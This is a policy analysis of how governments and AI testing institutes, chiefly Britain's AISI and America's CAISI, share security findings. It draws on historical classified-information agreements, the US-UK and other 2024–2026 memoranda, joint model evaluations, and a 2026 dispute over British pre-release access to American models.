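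| Recipient | Planning, training and enemy capabilities | Delivery systems | Weapon design | Who decides what the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 1955 | Yes | Not a listed purpose | No | The United States |
| Britain, 1958 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both governments, but the supplier alone for design |
| West Germany, 1959 | Yes | Yes | No | Both governments |
| NATO, 1964 | Yes | Yes | No | The United States |

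The agreements' rules on secrecy and use differ much less than the entries in this table. American negotiators mostly changed the list of purposes and who judges the need. West Germany had a say in that judgement, unlike NATO, perhaps because fifteen governments would have taken too long to decide jointly. Governments could structure an AI agreement the same way, sharing summary results and mitigations with many allies and elicitation methods with a few.

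### How a general security agreement works

The European Union has general security agreements with both the United States and Britain. It signed the American one in Washington on 30 April 2007 (Council of the EU, *Agreement between the European Union and the government of the United States*, 2007). The British one supplements the trade agreement that followed Brexit (Council of the EU, *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom*, 2021).

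If AISI wanted to send the European Commission a report, marked UK SECRET, on how an AI model had broken into a simulated hospital network, security officials on both sides would first have to agree that the Commission could protect such material. They would judge this against the detailed standards in a separate implementing arrangement. The responsible British officials work in the Cabinet Office. The EU has three offices for the task, one of them in the Commission.

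The Commission would then need to know how to treat a British marking. Each agreement has a table of equivalent levels, combined here:

| European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| TRES SECRET UE/EU TOP SECRET | UK TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET |
| SECRET UE | UK SECRET | SECRET |
| CONFIDENTIEL UE | No equivalent; Britain protects it as UK SECRET | CONFIDENTIAL |
| RESTREINT UE | UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | No equivalent |

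The gap in the bottom row is a problem for AI findings. AISI could mark a report OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and send it under the British agreement. The American agreement covers US information only if it is CONFIDENTIAL or higher, so it would not protect the sensitive but unclassified material that CAISI mostly handles. CAISI would have to get its findings classified or protect them another way.

AISI's report would reach the Commission through a central registry, encrypted to British requirements if sent electronically. Only officials with a need to know and the right clearance could read it. Under the American agreement, by contrast, a registry officer at the Council of the EU normally forwards written American material to the Commission and all the member states, unless the Americans have an operational reason to address it to specific officials. An American agency that wanted only the Commission's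 AI experts to read a finding would have to use that exception.

The Commission could not pass AISI's report to Japan, a contractor or the model's developer without Britain's prior written consent. It would normally have to ask each time, but the two sides can agree standing procedures for particular categories of information, which would suit urgent warnings about software flaws. Under the British agreement, if a court or a parliamentary inquiry demands a document, the recipient must tell the supplier and take its views into account, but the recipient's own law may still require it to hand the document over without the supplier's consent.

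Both agreements provide for security visits, which the public text of the 1958 agreement does not. The British agreement says that security officials "shall" visit each other, as often as the two sides agree, to assess how well the arrangements work. The American agreement says only that officials "may be permitted" to visit after consultation, but the host must then help them determine whether their own government's secrets are safe.

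If the Commission lost AISI's report or suspected a leak, it would have to tell Britain immediately, investigate and report the results. Under the American agreement, the recipient must also explain what it has done to prevent another loss. Neither agreement sets a penalty, and both leave disputes to consultation. A supplier unhappy with the explanation can stop sending secrets, as it can at any time.

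The British agreement is explicitly not "a basis to compel the provision or exchange of classified information". The American agreement has no such sentence, but none of its articles requires either side to share anything. AISI could therefore discover a dangerous capability and comply fully with the agreement without telling the Commission. Governments that want a duty to warn each other have to establish it elsewhere.

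They can do that without renegotiating the security rules, since both agreements allow compatible additions. The EU and the United States made such an addition for launches of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. The text from the Council of the EU describes a continuing exchange of information as "indispensable" to the launches and refers to the 2007 agreement for the rules on protecting secrets. An AI arrangement could likewise specify which findings to send and how soon, and leave their protection to the existing agreement.

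Either side can leave the American agreement on ninety days' notice. The British agreement ends automatically if the trade agreement does, so a dispute over tariffs or fishing could in principle end the exchange of classified information. After either agreement ends, each side must still protect the information it has already received.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea are American allies, and both face North Korean missiles. As the Carnegie Endowment (2019) pointed out, neither could monitor North Korea well enough alone, so both would gain from sharing intelligence. But Japan ruled Korea as a colony from 1910 to 1945, and many South Koreans opposed giving it military secrets. In 2012 the South Korean government tried to sign a general security agreement with Japan without telling the public, and the plan collapsed when the public found out.

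The three allies worked around the problem in December 2014, when their defence ministries signed the *Trilateral Information Sharing Arrangement* (2014), which covers only North Korea's nuclear and missile threats and is not legally binding. If Japan wanted to tell South Korea about a missile launch, it would give the information to the US Defense Department. The department would mark it with the equivalent American classification and pass it to Seoul under a 1987 security agreement between the United States and South Korea. South Korean secrets went to Japan through the department in the same way, under a 2007 agreement between the United States and Japan.

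Japan and South Korea didn't need to promise each other secrecy because each had already promised it to the United States, which passed information between them. According to Asia Business Daily's *Defense Committee Chairman Min Hong-cheol*, they used this indirect route because of public opposition to direct exchange. It added a step to every message and let the United States see everything they shared. An AI institute could also send findings through a trusted third country, but its warnings would then depend on that country's speed and willingness to pass them on.

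After years of American pressure, Japan and South Korea signed a direct agreement in Seoul on 23 November 2016. The *Agreement on the Protection of Classified Military Information*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has most of the provisions in the EU agreements, including written consent for release to third countries, security visits and immediate reporting of leaks. It is more cautious than those agreements in two ways. Its table of equivalent classification levels stops at SECRET, with no row for top secret information. It also renews automatically for only one year at a time unless either side gives ninety days' notice, so each government has to decide every August whether to stay.

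The agreement set rules for protecting shared data but did not require either government to share any. This limit mattered in December 2018, when Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol plane. South Korea said the ship had been rescuing a North Korean vessel. The two sides could have tested the accusation by comparing data on radar frequencies, but Kim (2019) reported that the agreement was proving useless in the dispute.

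The next quarrel nearly ended the agreement. In July 2019 Japan restricted exports of three materials that South Korean technology companies needed, and in August it removed South Korea from its list of preferred trading partners. South Korea responded that month by giving notice that it would leave the intelligence agreement. On 22 November, six hours before the agreement was due to expire, President Moon Jae-in suspended the notice. Do (2019) reported that he did so on condition that Japan reverse its trade measures. South Korea was using the intelligence agreement to bargain over trade, and the yearly renewal made this easy.

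South Korea had only suspended its notice, and its officials maintained that they could leave the agreement at any time (WGBH, 2019), apparently without waiting for the next August. The uncertainty lasted until 21 March 2023, when South Korea withdrew both the original notice and its suspension, according to Asia Business Daily's *Complete Normalization of 'Korea-Japan GSOMIA'*. Five days earlier, a new president, Yoon Suk-yeol, had met the Japanese prime minister in Tokyo. Because the agreement had never lapsed, the two countries did not have to negotiate a new one, which Carnegie had thought would be hard.

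The two countries kept exchanging information during the dispute, but not often. The Asia Business Daily counted 29 exchanges between November 2016 and October 2019, during which North Korea carried out one nuclear test and launched 25 missiles. In late 2022 it counted only 11 since Yoon took office that May, against more than 20 North Korean provocations, and described the agreement as virtually useless. That seems too harsh, because exchanges had become more frequent per month, although they had fallen relative to North Korean actions, from about one per action to about one for every two. The count also doesn't measure whether any single exchange was useful.

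Neither the radar dispute nor the trade dispute was about a leak. Both governments had accepted detailed rules for protecting each other's secrets, but those rules did not make them want to share. The agreement was still useful because it kept a channel open until relations improved. Trust remains limited. In June 2026 the two defence ministers agreed to pursue talks on AI, but The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, Japan defense chiefs vow continued cooperation, sidestep sensitive logistics pact* reports that their statement omitted a military supply agreement that Japan has long wanted. President Lee Jae Myung had said that public feeling in South Korea made such an agreement difficult.

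### American limits on South Korea in 2026

Even a close ally with a long-standing security agreement can lose access to some shared intelligence. In March 2026 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, told parliament that North Korea was suspected of enriching uranium at Kusong. The United States protested that he had revealed American intelligence. The Standard's *US limits intel sharing on North Korea over Seoul comments* relays reports that the United States began withholding some satellite information in early April but continued to share intelligence on North Korean military activity as before.

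*US-S. Korea intelligence rift adds to bilateral strains* (Teo, 2026) reports that the limits were still in place in mid-October. Their extent is less certain. In *Spy agency denies report US only shares intelligence on NK missiles* (The Korea Times, 2026), South Korea's intelligence service denies that the United States now shares only information about missiles. *South Korean officials can’t agree on why US curbed intel sharing* (Oh, 2026) reports that officials still disagreed about the cause and seriousness of the problem.

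Chung and Lee maintain that academic papers and news reports had already made Kusong public knowledge. They may be right, but an official who has seen both the public evidence and an ally's secret evidence can struggle to prove which he was repeating. AI officials would face this problem often, because so much about a model's abilities is public. A minister who relied on AISI's published results to warn parliament about a model could still anger an ally that had told him the same thing in secret.

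## Agreements between AI testing institutes, 2024 to 2026

The AI testing institutes have mostly relied on memoranda and joint statements, which are easier to sign than a general security agreement because they are not legally binding. The most important is a memorandum of understanding between Britain and the United States. Michelle Donelan, the British science secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, signed it on 1 April 2024, five months after their governments announced the two institutes.

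### The US–UK memorandum of 2024

The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises what the institutes "intend" to do:

- develop a shared approach to evaluations, including the methods, infrastructure and processes behind them
- carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information "across the breadth of their activities", as far as national laws and contracts allow

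The Financial Times' *US UK ink AI pact modeled on intel sharing agreements* (2024) reported that the institutes modelled their partnership on the one between GCHQ and the NSA. The memorandum resembles the UKUSA agreement in its breadth and in covering methods as well as conclusions. The Financial Times also reported that AISI's tests for misuse drew on experts from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

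The terms are much weaker than UKUSA's, though. The published summary lacks UKUSA's duties to send material without waiting for a request and to tell the other side about a withheld method. If CAISI found a much better way to elicit hacking skills from a model, it could keep this from the UK without breaking any term in the summary.

The reference to contracts also lets companies influence what the institutes share. An institute normally gets an unreleased model under an agreement with its developer. If the agreement barred CAISI from discussing the model abroad, CAISI could tell AISI nothing about it and still comply with the memorandum. In effect, the developer can have originator control over a government's findings.

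UK AISI's notice, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, described a more ambitious deal in which the institutes would also "share model access". The government's summary omits this, although an ally needs access to run its own tests. Neither institute owns the models, so sharing access would presumably have needed the developers' agreement.

The governments were at least open about the arrangement. The British summary appeared the day after the signing, and UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) shows that ministers told both Houses about it on 16 April. Congress, by contrast, had waited nearly four years to hear about the Quebec Agreement.

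### Two models tested before release

By the end of 2024 the institutes had gone further than the summary required by testing two models before their public release. The first was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published four weeks later, covers the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and how well its safeguards worked.

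Both institutes called the evaluation joint, but each ran its own tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes AISI's description of "separate but complementary tests" and notes that the published biology results came only from the American side. AISI may have thought its own biology results too sensitive to publish, or left most of that subject to the Americans.

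The most worrying findings concerned biology and safeguards. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, reviewed them in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. With bioinformatics tools, the model could match human experts on some research tasks, and the tests also exposed significant weaknesses in its safeguards. The group's alarm is unsurprising because it was campaigning for more testing, but the institutes exist to detect models that combine skill in biology with weak safeguards.

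The two institutes still published a good deal of detail. An appendix to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) contains the prompt that the American testers used to grade the model's answers automatically in the safeguard tests. Another evaluator could copy that prompt without asking either government.

The second model was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. Within two weeks, US AISI and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. This time the tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and the technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) again has separate chapters for American and British work. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its own account of the model's safety but did not include the results, so the public had to get them from the institutes.

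When the institutes test separately, neither has to give the other its test questions, which suits governments that guard them. If both find the same capability using different tasks, the finding is also more convincing than one test run twice. But when their results differ, it can be hard to tell why. A higher score from AISI than from CAISI could mean that AISI elicited more from the model or that it set easier tasks.

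Both exercises involved sensitive material for a time, since the institutes had access to unreleased commercial models. Within weeks of the models' release, the institutes published most of what the public knows about the results. They may have exchanged more dangerous findings in private, but nothing they published describes such an exchange.

AISI's website lists no further joint assessment of a model by the two institutes between December 2024 and July 2026. They then examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. Because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, the institutes could test it and share their findings with each other without the developer's permission.

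On 18 September 2025, the US and UK governments signed a much wider technology deal at Chequers that covers their institutes as well as nuclear energy and quantum computing. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* commits CAISI and AISI to work towards best practice in measurement and standards, a better understanding of the most advanced models, and exchanges of staff. It contains nothing specific about joint testing before release or sharing findings between the institutes. Its terms leave existing agreements unchanged, so the 2024 memorandum presumably continued.

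The 2025 deal isn't binding either, and each country can leave by giving notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. The deal also takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate economic deal between the two countries, so stalled tariff negotiations could hold up cooperation between their AI testers. South Korea's threat to leave its intelligence agreement with Japan over export controls shows the danger of this kind of link.

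### The Network and its joint exercises

The Network began in San Francisco in November 2024 with the same ten members it has now. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the United States would be its first chair and that the members wanted "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations". In December 2025 the Network took its present name, which drops the word "safety", and narrowed its purpose to the science of measuring AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Britain is coordinating the Network in 2026.

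The members had already begun to test models together. In October and November 2024, staff from CAISI, AISI and the Singapore institute ran the same three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. The first tests school mathematics, the second tests whether a model invents answers that a given text doesn't support, and the third tests general knowledge in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but the members mainly wanted to learn how to run a test jointly. Their experts met weekly to coordinate the work.

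Tests have shown that small differences in method can change the results, even with the same model and questions, so a government that receives a score from an ally also needs to know how the ally ran the test.

The members planned a broader second exercise before the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The third exercise, published that July, tested AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that the members wanted to improve their methods, not rank models. It names Britain, Singapore and Japan as leaders and lists six other participants, including Australia. The United States is the only member of the Network it does not mention.

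None of these exercises seems to have required a secure channel. The first used public questions and a public model. The third came closer to hazardous subjects, but Australia drew on experts from private companies and a university, which would have been difficult if the material had been classified. The exercises would have given an attacker little information that was not already public.

In February 2026 the members published eight areas of agreement on how to run evaluations. One was that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The members also listed questions on which they had not agreed, including what information evaluators should share, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

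The Network's members completed their first best-practice document that July, when they met in Seoul. It is for outside evaluators as well as governments and, according to AISI, covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, eliciting capabilities and keeping logs. It gives members a common way to describe a test. The Canadian institute published its guide on withholding hazardous details at the same time, but only as its own view. The Network therefore still had no common rule about which details members should keep secret or with whom they could share them.

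### The bilateral texts of 2026

Britain also began making more agreements with individual allies. AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 attracted interest abroad. Later that month Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Four bilateral texts followed between May and November.

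Britain and Australia signed a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the two countries will share research findings and information on what the most advanced models can do, including how attackers could use them, and may exchange staff. The *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also lists joint research and notes that Australia was still setting up its institute. Australia would therefore probably learn more from the exchange than Britain at first.

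The German statement followed on 30 June. Three weeks earlier, Germany's National Security Council had decided to create an institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). In the statement, reproduced in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, the two governments promise to share best practice on evaluation, including what advanced AI means for cybersecurity. The German minister describes the cooperation as "open by design" and consistent with the powers of the EU's AI Office, probably to reassure other EU members that Germany was not making a private deal. But the statement has no rule on whether Germany could pass a sensitive British finding to Brussels, which a British official would want to know.

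The UK-Canada text of 13 October comes closest to an arrangement for sharing classified information. It renews a partnership from May 2024 and covers risks, capabilities and evaluation methods. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises better information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Britain and Canada can therefore keep their testing partnership informal and send sensitive findings through a system that already has rules on clearances and passing information on. The announcement does not specify which findings count as sensitive or how quickly either side should send them.

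Norway is not a member of the Network, but British and Norwegian ministers agreed a statement of intent on 12 November. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* covers best practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced models can do. Exchanges on cybersecurity will go through Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the Norwegian security authority, NSM. The two sides have committed only to "explore" this work. The statement creates no legal obligations and leaves their existing agreements intact, so any rules they already have for protecting secrets still apply.

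The table compares what Britain and its partners have published about these four texts with a fifth, more detailed text that Australia and Canada published on 5 March 2026.

| | What they will share | Classified information | Onward release | Ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Australia (May) | Capabilities, risks, testing practice, research findings | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| UK–Germany (June) | Best practice on evaluation, expertise | No mention | No mention | No mention |
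| UK–Canada (October) | Capabilities, risks, evaluation methods | Five Eyes channels for "sensitive reporting" | No mention | No mention |
| UK–Norway (November) | Best practice, knowledge of capabilities and risks | No mention, but cyber matters go through security agencies | No mention | No mention |
| Australia–Canada (March) | Risks, methods, tools, evaluations | Excluded | Reasonable notice to the supplier | Six months' notice |

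The entries for Britain and Australia come from summaries of their memorandum, and the full text may well contain rules like those Australia agreed with Canada. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) "does not authorise the sharing of classified, sensitive or protected information" that carries a security classification. The two institutes could share an unclassified jailbreak, but not a report that either government had marked secret. They could make a separate arrangement for other exchanges.

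Each country normally has to treat what it receives as confidential, but the rule on passing it on is weak. If Australia told Canada about an unpatched jailbreak, Canada could tell Japan without Australia's consent. Canada would only have to "seek to provide reasonable notice" to Australia and tell Japan that the information was confidential. Even the nuclear arrangement of 1948, which the British later found unsatisfactory, required consultation before either side told anyone else.

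The memorandum's duty of confidence does not cover information that is already public, that the recipient already holds without such a duty, or that the recipient can prove it discovered independently. A Canadian official could warn the public about a model's hacking ability based on published tests, even if Australia had reported the same finding in confidence. A similar rule might have helped in the dispute over South Korea's disclosure about Kusong, although the two governments could still have disagreed about which source the minister had used.

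Australia and Canada also gave themselves 30 days to name responsible officials and 180 days to write a work plan, but set no deadline for reporting a dangerous finding. If either country ends the memorandum, the two will consult about "outstanding matters". Unlike the EU's security agreements and the amended 1958 agreement, the memorandum has no clause that expressly keeps the duty of confidence in force after it ends.

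### What CAISI and AISI bring

These allies turn to Britain partly because it has a large and active institute. But CAISI has advantages that AISI can't easily match, chiefly that it is part of the government of the country where most leading developers are based. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release. It had also renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's policies. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

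The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, with evaluators from other agencies. They take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI has led since November 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the taskforce's experts come from the NSA, the National Institutes of Health, and the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce.

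CAISI needs experts with access to secret information for some tests. Only they may be able to tell whether a model has correctly answered a question about the design of a nuclear weapon, and the question itself may be Restricted Data. CAISI may therefore be least able to share its most valuable findings with AISI under an informal memorandum.

AISI has roughly $80 million a year against CAISI's $10 million, so it can afford to build simulated networks and repeat long tests many times. It also gives away some of the tools it develops. CAISI can use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, without any agreement.

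AISI does not depend on CAISI for access to models. Posts on AISI's website describe voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and a partnership with Microsoft announced in May 2026. However, AISI's access is less certain than CAISI's because the companies are mostly American, and the US government can forbid them to share a model abroad.

AISI can therefore offer thorough model testing, for which it has the staff and money, while CAISI can offer classified knowledge and close contact with developers. In 1958 Britain similarly offered the work of independent specialists in exchange for help from a larger American programme. But AISI publishes so much that the United States can learn a good deal from it without sharing anything in return.

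### CAISI's troubles in 2026

CAISI's usefulness as a partner also depends on who runs it and what the White House allows it to do. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, left within a week. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* cites reports that the administration forced him out because he had worked for Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026), dated 21 July, reports that his successor, Chris Fall, had also left. The administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, became acting director.

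CAISI was losing influence over the same period. According to the Hindustan Times report on the halt to CAISI's model assessments, White House officials made it take down its announcement of the May agreements, and a national security memo in June named security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. In July the White House also did not name it among the participants in Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies.

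On 8 November, CAISI still had no permanent director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped publishing, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give it more money and support. Two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

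Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more funding. With more funding, CAISI could offer Britain's AISI more, but because of possible White House interference, British officials might no longer know whether CAISI had reported everything it found.

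The halt in publication makes private sharing more important, because AISI can no longer learn of CAISI's findings from its reports. The published terms of the 2024 memorandum state an intention to share information, but they do not require CAISI to send AISI findings it has decided not to publish, or even to disclose that they exist. If the White House now decides what CAISI may release, AISI may also need White House approval to see unpublished results, whatever the two institutes have agreed.

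## The 2026 dispute over British access to American models

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, and most of the leading developers are American. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models. In September it reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI in private to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Public documents record the June order, but most information about the September request comes from anonymous officials.

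### The June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a related model with weaker safeguards. The order covered users in allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone within a day.

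According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Amazon and other companies had warned the administration that criminals could jailbreak the models. The letter cited a different risk, that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Lutnick applied to the whole world a rule that concerns particular countries, including China and Russia. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although his department had advised since 2009 that remote use of software did not count as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

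The order made no exception for allied governments, so it presumably covered AISI's staff too. But AISI had already done its early testing. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order blocked that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

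Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and Anthropic said these were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide the next day. The US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) noted that the department and the company had negotiated all this out of public view.

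### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The company added that it was working with the US government to widen access, including to international partners, as quickly as possible. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model for testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Unnamed British officials cited by the Financial Times feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

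AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap that month in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne had already complained, in a letter of 7 September, that AISI had left his committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). De Zoete's letter, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, says Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". Anthropic had therefore restricted testing of the model by nationality, without singling out Britain. De Zoete also told Byrne that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

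On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* cites a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Neither company would comment, and the White House did not respond.

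The White House very probably made the request, since unnamed officials on both sides confirmed it. But no named source has said when it did so, which models the request covered or whether OpenAI complied. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. The date of the request matters because only a request made before 1 September could explain why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1.

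### The reported reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed course and American developers could again give AISI early access. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the Telegraph attributed the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

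Narayan spoke at Imperial College London the next day. He said AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's newest. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that the government had spent weeks working with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The word "retain" suggests that Britain had never lost access, whereas the Telegraph had reported that Washington was restoring it. Ministers have never confirmed losing access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

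The one example he named proves little about the dispute, because the September reports concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. When asked about access, he was confident but did not promise it would last. The Indian Express reported him as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

| Claim | Confirmed by a named person or organisation | Other reports |
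|---|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | AISI's director | Financial Times |
| The White House asked the companies to hold models back | Nobody | Unnamed US and British officials |
| OpenAI complied | Nobody | None |
| The White House withdrew the request | Nobody | The Telegraph |
| AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October | Narayan | None needed |

Later events suggest that AISI was still working with OpenAI. On 1 December it published tests of GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest simulated network, which had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in just over five hours the first time AISI used the test. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the models ran without the safeguards that usually stop them from helping attackers. OpenAI therefore probably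 gave AISI special versions, though it is unclear whether AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. AISI plans to test other companies' models the same way, but no public result yet shows that it has received an unreleased Anthropic model since the dispute.

On 24 October the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for more testing, but it can't give AISI a right to access the models.

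### Who should test first?

The senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the request. He said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". He added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

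The security argument has some merit. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, and each new group of users increases the risk of a leak. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra at about the time that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Either American agencies had already finished testing Astra, or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed.

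In a statement quoted by Business Standard, the British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. Events in October supported this. AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that websites everywhere use, and on 22 October governments and companies around the world took sites offline to protect them. If an American agency had learned of such a flaw first and repaired only American systems, British websites would have stayed exposed, and the repairs could have alerted attackers.

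Keeping a model from AISI also does not address the larger danger that a hostile state will steal it. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the leading companies could not stop such a theft. If he is right, giving a few British testers supervised access would probably increase the risk of a leak only slightly.

The two positions are compatible if the American review is short. Britain could accept a delay of a week or two for urgent repairs if it knew when it would get access, but the reported request did not include a date.

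### How a request could interrupt British testing

Developers give AISI access to their models under voluntary agreements and can legally withhold any model. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

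The White House therefore only had to persuade the companies. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a fuller account of Politico's story on the Greek news site Enikos, describes them as having to choose between withholding models from AISI and displeasing the White House. Anthropic had already displeased it. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply chain risk". In June the Commerce Department forced it to switch off its two newest models. The British government could offer Anthropic nothing that mattered as much as avoiding further measures like these.

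An informal request is also harder to challenge than an order. A customer could challenge Lutnick's letter in court and senators could ask about it, but the September request left no public text for a court to review. Congress had to pass a law in 1946 to make the ban on nuclear cooperation binding, whereas a White House office may have interrupted AI testing in 2026 with a message to two companies. Britain had no grounds for complaint under the 2024 memorandum because it is not binding.

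In January 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the British government gives no running commentary on which models it is testing, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This presumably protects companies' release plans, but it also keeps the public from knowing when a developer has stopped cooperating.

A legal right to test models would help only partly. The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand documents and evaluate models, but the EU still lost access to Mythos in June because Anthropic had to obey the American order first. A similar British law could pressure a company that wanted to sell a model in Britain, but it would probably do little about a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

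### Results behind American classification

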